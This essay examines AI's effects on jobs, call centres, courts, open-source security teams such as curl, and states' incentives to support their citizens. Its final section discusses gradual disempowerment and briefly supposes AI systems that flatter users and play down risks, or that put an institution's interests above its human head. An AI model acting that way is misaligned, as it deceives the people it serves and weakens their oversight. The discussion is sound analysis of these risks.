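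Licensing therefore protects a profession best where the law requires a person to do the work rather than approve it. Whether such a rule also improves the work depends on which errors people and AI systems each make. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which each decision-maker in a chain may correct earlier errors or introduce new ones. In the model, whoever has the higher ratio of corrections to new errors should go last.

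Suppose 20% of draft decisions are wrong, and a person and an AI system review them in turn. The person corrects 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct decisions, a ratio of 30. The AI corrects 50% and spoils 5%, a ratio of 10. The reviewer with the higher ratio should go last. If that is the person, 7.3% of final decisions are wrong, compared with 9.3% if the AI goes last. If the AI improves until it spoils only 1%, its ratio rises to 50 and it should go last. The error rate is then 5.7%, and a law that kept the person last would raise it to 6.1%. Removing the person would raise it to 10.8%, so in this example the profession no longer makes the final decision but is still useful. Real people may add less. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone did better than people and AI together.

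They also suggest that governments may need to license AI agents to work in fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure. Licensing could make the agents safer, but it would end human professionals' monopoly in those fields.

Licensing requirements can also keep people who have lost one job from taking another. The consultants Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues estimate in *Workforce in motion* (2026) that roughly 85% of growing jobs in the United States require credentials or certifications. A clerk whose office closes, for example, cannot work as a nurse without first qualifying, even if hospitals are short of nurses.

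### Why organisations copy one another

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field become alike for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. Laws and powerful partners push them in the same direction, managers trained in the same schools make similar choices, and organisations that are unsure what to do imitate those that seem successful. AcaWiki's summary of Hannan and Freeman's article *The population ecology of organizations* points to a conflict between their approach and DiMaggio and Powell's.

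If DiMaggio and Powell are right, a bank may replace its analysts with AI because other banks have, before anyone knows whether doing so saves money. The spread of AI would then be weak evidence that AI does the work better or more cheaply. AI-run firms might also imitate human ones. If lenders deal only with companies that have a human director, an AI-run firm will appoint one and will look like any other company in the official register.

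Organisations that run copies of the same AI system also make the same mistakes. If 100 firms each have an independent 1% chance per year of a disastrous error, about one has a disaster in a typical year. If they all run the same AI system and it fails everywhere at once, there are no disasters in most years and 100 in a bad one. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and was probably made worse by automated trading. After such a failure, surviving human-run firms could win back customers if they still had enough staff to serve them.

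### The missing office jobs

Employment figures from 2025 and 2026 give an early, indirect test of these ideas. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an analysis by labour-market researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US. They found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million predicted by the trend from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from employers hiring fewer people rather than from workers losing their jobs.

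The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing partly supports these explanations. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the first job losses in finance, information and business services to late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared. These industries have kept growing with fewer staff. AI could explain this, but it could also be that firms had hired too many people and then stopped hiring.

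The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs also depends on the assumed growth trend. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly than that trend after 2019 even without AI, nearly all of the gap would disappear.

Entry-level hiring is somewhat better evidence of an effect from AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. Interest rates alone would not obviously cause this difference, but the industries that use AI most may also have hired the most beginners during the boom.

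The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports other studies with differing results. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and employment in the United States. A Stanford study of payroll records found that workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen behind their peers in other occupations, mainly because of weaker hiring. These findings can both be true, because young workers are a small part of the workforce and a change in their hiring may not show up in the total. The Stanford researchers describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI has caused.

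### Call centres and the Philippines

Call centres sell a fairly standard service, so under Carroll's theory they should suffer early. Global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak by October 2026, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It had fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, after no year-on-year falls since 2009. In middle-income countries, call centre employment kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT was launched, then stalled or fell while other office work grew. A general slump would have affected both, so this comparison is stronger evidence that AI is responsible than the 5.3% fall is. It doesn't rule out other causes specific to call centres, such as customers' use of apps and websites.

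Few of the people who leave move into better-paid work. Of those who change jobs, 10.8% go into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

Yet in the Philippines, contact centres and related businesses added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, to reach 1.68 million. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, also reports rapid growth in overseas call centres. One explanation is that AI is reducing the number of calls people handle while companies move the remaining ones to cheaper countries. That would fit Revelio Labs' finding that the decline began in rich countries. The Philippine figures come from an industry association and cover more than telephone work, so they are not directly comparable with the figures showing a decline.

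AI may also have helped the Philippine industry grow. The Straits Times cites a study in which AI assistance helped support workers solve 15% more problems per hour. If that happened across the whole industry in a single year, the same work would need 13% fewer people, and the industry would need roughly 19% more work from clients for employment to grow by the 3.7% it reported. Employment growth therefore does not rule out displacement by AI, since hiring might have been faster without it.

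The industry has lowered its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. The old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year, so the change may simply correct an overambitious plan. American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad could also be holding back investment, and their effect on total employment would look the same as AI's.

### Jobs are not organisations

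These figures count workers, whereas organisational ecology makes predictions about organisations opening and closing. A firm that hires fewer graduates has adapted without closing, and Hannan and Freeman expected that kind of adaptation to be slow. The large call centre company TP, for instance, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The figures therefore fit existing, human-owned companies replacing some of their staff at least as well as they fit AI-run newcomers driving those companies out. The agents in *OpenLife* earned almost nothing, so they were not yet serious competitors.

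The number of human-run firms could fall because they close or because they gradually become AI-run under the same name. To tell these apart, statisticians would need to record how much of each firm's work AI does, then compare how often human-run and AI-run firms open and close.

Reduced hiring can shrink a profession even if no firm closes and nobody is dismissed. Suppose a profession has 100,000 members, and each year 3% of them leave and 3,000 recruits join. If recruitment halves, about 77,000 members remain after 20 years, and the number keeps falling towards 50,000. Licensing would not prevent this, because it reserves work for qualified people but does not require anyone to train them.

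## How AI output uses up the capacity of human institutions

AI can overwhelm an institution without taking over anyone's job. Courts, journals and software projects depend on people to read submissions and decide what to do about them. Those people can judge only so many submissions a day, so anyone who uses AI to produce more leaves them less time for everyone else's.

### Effort as a filter

Writing a lawsuit, a research paper or a report of a software fault used to take hours or weeks. The time required unintentionally deterred many people with weak cases. If a fault report takes £200 worth of someone's time and a successful one earns £1,000, writing it is worthwhile only if it has at least a 20% chance of success. If AI cuts the cost to £2, a 0.2% chance is enough. Reviewers then receive far more reports, a smaller share of them deserve the reward, and each still takes time to check.

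The effort also kept out people with good cases who wrote badly or couldn't afford a lawyer, so institutions should have been receiving some of the new submissions all along.

### Why a small increase can cause a long delay

Consider an office that can handle 10 cases a day. If cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula gives the average time in days from arrival to decision:

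wait = 1/(10 − arrivals per day)

| Arrivals per day | Average wait in days | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 99 |
| 10 or more | No stable wait | Keeps growing |

At 9.5 new cases a day, the office can still keep up on average, but it has too little spare capacity to recover quickly from a busy spell. At 12 a day, the backlog grows by two cases a day, or 500 in a year of 250 working days.

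People who send in extra cases bear little of the delay they cause. When arrivals rise from 9 to 9.5 a day, the wait doubles from one day to two. The extra half case per day accounts for one day of waiting, while the nine existing cases each wait a day longer, which adds nine days. Other people therefore bear 90% of the extra waiting.

When a queue keeps growing, most institutions eventually spend less time on each case or turn some cases away, and some applicants give up. Overload can therefore lead to worse decisions rather than longer waits.

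### When accurate reports are harder to handle than false ones

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. In September 2025 its security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week of possible vulnerabilities (faults an attacker could exploit). Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that assessing a report took anywhere from hours to several days.

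Many of the early AI-written vulnerability reports sent to the curl team were false. By January 2026 the share that the team could confirm had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to a Russian news report, *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). The team then had to read, on average, more than 20 reports to find one real vulnerability, up from fewer than seven. In February it stopped paying rewards for reports.

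Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that false reports have almost disappeared since spring 2026, but the team has more work than ever. During one week in October it received about 10 new reports a day, roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier (*Daniel's week*, October 2026). Accurate reports also take longer to assess than bad ones, he said in a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Better AI can therefore increase the number of cases that arrive while reducing the number a team can handle.

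On 5 November, curl received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service the project had asked to join. Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last was wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created the weakness it described. Although 41 of the 45 identified a real problem, most were problems that no user had run into. Thirteen days later, 11 of the bugs were still waiting for a fix.

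### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by 2 November 2026. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 listed as reported to maintainers. In the previous eight weeks, the number of findings had grown by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed by only 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

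The true number of fixes is higher than VulnCheck's count. Anthropic (2026) knew of 629 patches for the 5,087 flaws it had reported, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this figure includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report, while VulnCheck used only the status in the ledger. It also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The ledger had more than doubled since September, so maintainers had had little time to deal with many of the reports. Some of the unfixed flaws are also not urgent. VulnCheck has tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited.

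Even so, both sets of figures show that people are struggling to keep up. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates, or 17%, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". It has sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything. This gets the reports out sooner but moves the checking from paid firms to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

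### A shared resource that one group cannot save

Stenberg thought that if Anthropic had not sent the 45 reports, someone else with similar tools would probably have found the same faults. If he was right, one company holding back would have done little to reduce the team's workload.

Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, study this problem with a model in which several populations draw on one resource. One population has a responsible policy, which makes restraint pay when the resource runs low. In the others, which they call greedy, taking more always pays. Restrained members of the responsible population restore the resource at a rate θ, and its unrestrained members use it up at a rate α. If the greedy populations together extract ᾱ, the resource holds steady when the share of restrained members in the responsible population is:

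x = (α + ᾱ)/(α + θ)

With α = 0.4 and θ = 1, the values that Vahmian and Paarporn use in their illustrations, the formula gives these shares:

| Total greedy extraction | Share of the responsible population that must hold back |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 93% |
| 1.0 | 100% |
| More than 1.0 | No share is enough |

The responsible population has to give up more and more to make room for the others. Once the others extract more than the responsible population can restore, it can't stop the resource from running out.

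Vahmian and Paarporn then let a leader choose how much each greedy population extracts. The leaders have some reason not to destroy the resource, because they would then get nothing. As the number of greedy populations grows, some of the resource survives if the responsible population's policy still rewards its members for joint restraint when the resource is nearly gone. With the paper's example values, the resource settles at about 28% of its maximum under a strong reward and 9% under a weaker one. Without such a reward, it falls towards zero. In some outcomes, no single leader could save the resource by stopping, because the others already take too much.

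If the resource is human attention, the populations could be the users of different AI services, and restoration could mean training new reviewers and keeping existing ones willing to work. The comparison is imperfect because the leaders in the model can see how much everyone takes, whereas a bug hunter rarely knows how many others are about to report the same fault. Unlike fish, reviewers can also protect themselves by refusing to read more, but the people who needed their judgement then go without it.

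### Courts that cannot turn people away

US federal courts cannot refuse cases wholesale, and *Pro Se Automation* predicts no influx of new judges. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner federal civil cases. The share in which people represented themselves had long averaged 11% and rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se* reports almost the same increase, from 11.33% to 16.94%, based on about 2.8 million filings. Self-represented filings reached 41,490 in 2025, nearly double the average before generative AI, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*.

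If self-represented cases start at 11% of the total and double while all others stay the same, the total rises by 11%. In the office example, the same rise would increase arrivals from 9 a day to 9.99 and the average wait from one day to 100 days. A real court would probably cut the time it spends on each case long before waits reached that length.

It is uncertain how much of the increase AI caused. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy relied on unreliable detection software and did not properly separate AI from other causes. If filings nearly doubled, almost half of those in 2025 were additional, but Shah and Levy's software found AI-generated text in only 18% of sampled filings by early 2026. Either the software misses a lot of AI help, such as advice on whether to sue, or something else is also driving the increase. The share may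 be higher in two California counties, where Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

The Georgetown response also objects to treating these people as a burden, since AI may be the only legal help they can afford. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, one litigant who speaks English as a second language called AI "a game changer". But some of the research described in that article found that AI had little effect on the outcome of cases. If that is right, many people can now get into court but are no more likely to win, and everyone in the queue waits longer. In October 2026 a Canadian appeal judge, Susan Griffin, warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience"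 to AI filings, as Mach (2026) reported in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*.

### Job applications, journals and question sites

In June 2025 the New York Times reported that people were submitting about 11,000 job applications a minute on LinkedIn, 45% more than a year earlier. Applicants can all send more applications and end up no better off. If 100 people compete for 10 jobs and each sends 20 applications instead of 10, employers have twice as much to read and still fill only 10 jobs, but anyone who sent only 10 applications would fall behind the others.

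Some academic reviewers are passing their work to AI. Nature reported in November 2025 that Pangram, a detection-software company, had classed about 21% of the reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-generated. The figure is an estimate, because detection software makes mistakes. Authors who expected an expert's judgement may have received a review they could have generated themselves in a minute.

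Question-and-answer sites have lost contributors instead. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, based on a comparison with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was harder to use. Many programmers presumably benefited from getting faster answers from AI, but those private answers don't add to the public record that others can search and correct.

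### The end of decomp.dev's public index

The website decomp.dev tracked volunteers' progress in reconstructing video games' source code from the finished programs, work that could take years for a single game. In October 2026 its founder, Luke Street, announced that AI had broken the community side of this work, according to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026). The site removed its public index and stopped accepting new projects, but existing projects keep their pages and historical data (Kicevski, 2026, *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*).

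Part of the reason is that the task has become much easier. Street accepts that AI can speed up the work considerably when people guide and review it, and players who only want an old game to run on a new computer are better off. But some people used AI to finish copies of volunteers' projects without contributing to the originals, or rushed to release barely working versions first. Progress bars that had rewarded slow work now rewarded whoever spent the most on AI, and checking standards across hundreds of projects was too much for one hobbyist. A quick conversion also may not give anyone the understanding needed to add features to the game.

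### AI as a reviewer's assistant

AI can also help people handle more cases. If it raises the office's capacity from 10 cases a day to 15 while arrivals rise from 8 to 12, the average wait falls from half a day to a third of a day. An institution becomes overloaded only if AI adds to its work faster than it adds to its capacity.

The curl project now uses AI to analyse its code and review changes. AI also makes it easy to produce a test that demonstrates a fault, which used to be one of the hardest parts of writing a report. Some of the patches that came with Anthropic's 45 findings were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to work out the fix. This help has not made up for the increase in reports. In October, Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that all the key maintainers were strained and overloaded.

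### What the remedies cost

Fees deter some submissions, as the effort of writing them once did, but they weigh most on people with little money. Filing a federal case in the United States costs $405, which is 27 hours' pay for someone who earns $15 an hour and a trivial sum for a large company. Self-represented filings have risen despite the fee. A deposit refunded for valid submissions would be fairer, but people would have to find the money first, and someone would still have to decide which submissions were valid.

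Limiting how many submissions each person can make avoids this problem. Each contributor to curl may now have only two proposed changes open at once, whether or not they use AI, so the rule also slows down careful people. Such limits work only if nobody can pose as several people. Enforcing them may require identity checks, which would exclude contributors who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

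Open membership can become too risky. Jazzband, a software collective, let anyone join and gave every member the power to change its shared code. Announcing its closure, Jannis Leidel wrote that only one in ten AI-generated contributions met projects' standards (quoted in Willison, 2026). Vetting members would be safer, but newcomers would lose an easy way to start.

The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its team could rest, although attackers were unlikely to pause. Since 26 October it has handled all but the most serious reports in public. More people can now help, but attackers have slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix.

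Senders could also do more of the checking. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws and verifies each finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Checking first makes reports more useful but delays them. Anthropic has confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report, so the people who could fix them may not know about them.

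Automated screening can reduce a queue quickly, but people give up some control over the decisions. Suppose an office that can handle 10 submissions a day receives 20, of which only two have merit. Software that passes 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones leaves 3.7 a day for people to read, and the wait falls to about four hours. But it also rejects a good submission every ten days on average, without anyone reading it. A right of appeal to a person would correct some of these mistakes, but if half of those rejected appealed, the office would have almost 12 cases a day and would be overloaded again.

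Screening would help curl less, because most of the reports it receives are accurate and the hard part is deciding which ones matter. Stenberg finds that AI is still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, but that the people who send in reports are bad at it too.

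## What happens to states that need their citizens less

A government might stop trying to serve its citizens if it no longer needed their taxes, military service or consent. *Gradual disempowerment* is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over the work that gave people that influence. It could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

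*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law willingly. Cultures need people to pass them on, so a belief that killed everyone who held it would die out.

AI could replace people in all these roles, including as artists, decision-makers and companions. Competition would then push organisations to use it, even if nobody wanted people to lose influence. A company that insisted on human managers would lose customers to one that didn't, and a government that kept people in charge of every military decision might fall behind a faster rival.

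Losses in one area would then cause losses in others. People with less income have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to win laws that protect their income. Governments and companies could also use AI to shape what people believe, which would make it harder for people to organise.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Households in the earlier example are only relatively disempowered, because their income rises from 60 to 100 units even as their share falls from 60% to 10%. Their disempowerment would be absolute if they could no longer secure what they need or change the decisions that govern their lives. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, a bleaker image than Butler's well-kept livestock.

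They think the process could become global and permanent, and could end in extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well. They argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

### What supporting people costs a state

Competition between states could turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment if looking after people were expensive. Suppose two states each own machines worth 1,000 units, which produce 100 units a year, and each state reinvests whatever it does not give to its people. The first gives them 40 units and grows by 6% a year, while the second gives them 10 and grows by 9%. After about 25 years at these rates, the second state is twice the size of the first. It may then be able to conquer its more generous rival, as in the Scientific American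 thought experiment.

The pressure is much weaker if people receive a fixed amount instead of a fixed share. Once each economy produces 1,000 units a year, giving people 40 units reduces growth only from 10% to 9.6%. A state that gives them 10 grows by 9.9%, but this advantage shrinks as both economies grow. If the two start equal, the less generous state never gets more than about 3% ahead. People would have lost nearly all their relative influence, but competition would give governments little reason to take away the 40 units. People could still lose their homes if 40 units no longer paid for the land they live on.

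David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, accepts that keeping people alive may be very cheap. In an interview with Wiblin, he imagined a "small rump of legacy humans" who nominally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, but produce nothing and make no decisions. He doubts that anyone would have to respect their property rights, though he does not think they are certain to lose them.

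### States that live on oil

Some governments already need their citizens' work less than others do. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government gets its income mainly from a natural resource, usually oil, rather than from taxes on its people. Many such countries are poorer and less democratic than one would expect given their resources, a pattern known as the *resource curse*.

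Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend this idea to AI in the essay series *The intelligence curse*. They argue that governments invest in people partly because the investment pays. Suppose that educating a child costs the state £100,000 and raises the child's future taxes by £150,000, so the state gains £50,000. If AI lowers wages until the extra tax is only £20,000, the state loses £80,000 on each child. Parents may still want human teachers, but the treasury no longer has a financial reason to pay them.

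Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people as officials, doctors and soldiers, but AI could eventually replace them too. Oil also runs out, whereas AI would not, so the rulers of an oil state have a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do.

The comparison has limits because a government can sell oil abroad for decades without a productive economy at home, whereas AI depends on chips, power stations and a long chain of suppliers. People keep some bargaining power as long as they run these, although Mohseni's model suggests that only suppliers AI cannot replace would benefit.

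### What research on the resource curse has found

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. But such comparisons can confuse cause and effect. Suppose two countries each earn £10 billion a year from oil, and the rest of the economy produces £10 billion in one and £190 billion in the other. Oil is 50% of the first economy and 5% of the second. Bad government may have kept the first country's other industries small and left it dependent on oil, but comparing the two countries would make it look as if dependence on oil had made the first one poor.

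Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by comparing countries with their own past, going back to 1800 in some cases. In 2011 they reported that growing income from natural resources did not generally make countries less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hinder democracy after about 1980, once many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on whether the money goes straight to the rulers. AI income might then be more dangerous in a country where the state owns the AI companies than in one where it taxes many private firms.

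Countries with similar resource income can treat their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades, and both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore overstates the case by listing Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

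Norway is the best-known exception. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and by 2025 its oil fund held more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per inhabitant. But Norway was already a stable democracy with an efficient civil service and little corruption when it found oil, as the economist Steinar Holden points out. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

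This is somewhat reassuring for the older democracies, which may receive much of the income from AI. It is less reassuring for countries whose institutions are weak before that income arrives. Norway also still needed its people's work throughout its oil boom, so its experience may not fully apply to AI.

### When rulers have less to fear

Eibl and Hertog attribute the contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea to the threats their rulers faced. An autocrat who fears a revolt may spend oil money on clinics and schools to prevent one, even though the spending brings in no tax revenue. People's ability to threaten a government can therefore protect them, as can their usefulness to it.

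*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that AI could remove the protection citizens get from being able to riot and strike. European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots threatened their safety and strikes stopped production. Suppose welfare costs £20 billion a year, and without it there is a 10% chance each year of unrest that does £300 billion of damage. The expected damage is £30 billion a year, so welfare is cheaper. If surveillance halves the chance of unrest, the expected damage falls to £15 billion, and a purely selfish government would stop paying for welfare. Automated factories that kept running during a strike could have the same effect by halving the damage.

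There is some evidence that surveillance helps governments suppress unrest. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that facial-recognition technology had this effect in China, where local governments bought it after unrest. Drago and Laine add that rulers could withdraw concessions once a threat had passed.

Governments could come to depend on AI companies instead of on their citizens. As wages fell, a government would lose income tax revenue just when more people needed welfare, and would have to negotiate with the companies over new taxes. Carvalho warns that a few dominant companies could threaten to cut off a whole country's access to AI, much like a national strike. Wealthy families might also escape taxation by producing for themselves. A family that owns a car factory pays tax on its profits and on its workers' wages. If the factory instead makes robots that grow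 the family's food and clean its house, there are no sales or wages to tax.

This last scenario needs robots that can do almost any physical job, which do not exist in 2026. The threat of a cut-off also depends on a few companies controlling the best models. Carvalho accepts that cheap models anyone can run would remove most of that power.

### The comparison with colonialism

Carvalho's essay explores an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He considers the effect of colonialism on indigenous societies its closest precedent. Colonial governments took land and children, and suppressed rituals, hunting and traditional politics. Many communities lost skills that had sustained them for thousands of years, along with the people who could have taught those skills.

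He fears that AI could start a similar decline without conquest. When DeepMind's coding system improved from the level of the median competitor to beating 85% of competitors, students had less reason to learn to code. The next group of students might be less skilled, so the same system would beat 95% of them without having improved. Falling skills would encourage more automation. Young people would also have fewer skilled colleagues to learn from, and fewer neighbours with steady jobs to imitate.

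Go provides evidence both that people give up on a skill once AI surpasses them and that they keep improving. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, retired after losing to DeepMind's AlphaGo, saying that it could not be defeated. But other players studied its moves and improved, and in 2023 one of them beat a leading program by exploiting its weaknesses. Go players still compete mainly against one another, and audiences enjoy watching them, so they have more reason to keep practising than a programmer whose customers care only about working software.

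Colonial history is weak evidence that competition alone would cause such a collapse. Indigenous people lost their skills after colonizers took their land, broke up their families and denied them a say in government. Someone who loses a job to software usually keeps a home, a family and a vote. That history is better evidence that skills can disappear for generations once a community loses the institutions that pass them on.

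The history of forced labour weakens the claim that being useful protects people. Colonial rulers in many places badly needed indigenous workers and forced them to work. The economist Melissa Dell found that Peruvian districts that had supplied forced labour to colonial mines were still poorer than their neighbours almost two centuries after the practice ended. Enslaved people were useful too, but workers gained from being needed mainly where they could also strike, leave, vote or revolt.

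The colonies most like Korinek's model are those where settlers wanted land more than labour. The historian Patrick Wolfe, whom Carvalho cites, argued that settlers there tried to replace the native population rather than employ it. But those settlers used force, and they answered to governments in which the native population had no say. In 2026, by contrast, the citizens of democracies still elect the governments that regulate AI companies.

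Carvalho's milder example, the samurai, may be a closer match. Japan's hereditary warriors lost their purpose in the nineteenth century, when conscripts with modern rifles could defeat them. In 1876 the government replaced their stipends with bonds that gave most of them a much smaller income. The following year its conscript army crushed a samurai rebellion. The samurai survived and many found other work, an option that people would not have if AI could do every job.

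### Pensioners and voters

Pensioners have kept their income and political influence after leaving work, and if anything they have too much influence over people who still work. Governments in ageing democracies tend to spend more on pensions over time and less on education and families. The Political Quarterly describes how older people's voting power leads governments to keep inflation low to protect pensions, which sometimes lowers wages and raises unemployment.

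Pensioners have powerful allies in workers, who have reason to protect pensions because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. If AI did all the work, most people would depend on the few who controlled it, and those few would lack a similar reason to support them because they would not expect to become poor.

*How to Count AIs* answers the objection that AI-run corporations would disempower people by saying that people would keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Drago and Laine also think democracy could break the intelligence curse, so the disagreement is about whether democracy would last. Voting rights have survived in most of Western Europe long after the threat of revolution faded, which suggests that rights can outlive the conditions that produced them. But these countries needed workers and soldiers the whole time, so nobody has seen what happens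 to a democracy that needs neither.

### Who would let it happen?

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If the systems earn wages, competition among them might push their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax that pay at more than 50%. Davidson expects power to become concentrated among humans, with some becoming extremely powerful.

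Davidson also asks why the leaders of a few countries and companies would keep competing until they themselves lost control. They could ask AI advisers for honest warnings, and perhaps for help reaching an agreement. Because the process would be slow, people could respond as problems appeared. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by AI that does what its owners want is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

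Kulveit replied that people nominally in charge of a state or large company often serve it more than they control it. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends it. AI built to serve an institution might likewise put the institution's interests ahead of those of the person who heads it.

British kings lost their power partly through open conflict. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne after another struggle with Parliament. Later monarchs, who knew of these examples, gave up their remaining powers more peacefully. If rulers lost control to AI in the same way, an open conflict would probably come before the quiet decline.

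Davidson's own attempt to strengthen the argument seems more plausible. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies spread across several rival blocs, with customers who prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. People who want honest advice can still buy it, but they use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Leaders could then prefer not to hear the truth even when they have access to it.

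AI could also make citizens more powerful. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests. It might read a 900-page housing bill and tell a tenant which clause would raise her rent, work that usually only organised groups can afford. But a million such systems writing to the same few legislators would overload them, as courts are already overloaded. A government could also use its own AI to answer every message without changing the bill.

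A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argued that *corrigible* AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it, would solve the problem. Corrigible AI would help most if citizens could correct the systems that affect them. If only a company's owners or a government's leaders could correct those systems, corrigible AI might strengthen their control over everyone else.

### Resistance

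Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Their account covers how one loss leads to another but leaves out reactions that would slow the process. People who lose work or status may form movements, found parties or break machines.

To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose people start with 100 points of economic influence and 100 of political influence, and AI directly reduces their economic influence by 30 points.

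| How the two kinds of influence are linked | Economic influence | Political influence |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 70 | 100 |
| Each point lost in one costs half a point in the other | 60 | 80 |
| Each point lost in one costs 0.9 points in the other | 0 | 10 |
| Each economic point lost provokes a political gain of half a point, and each political point gained wins back half an economic point | 76 | 112 |

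Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect a link between the two kinds of influence, but in this example people become totally disempowered only if the link is very strong. With half-point links, the losses level off. If people resist effectively, they end up with more political influence than they had at the start.

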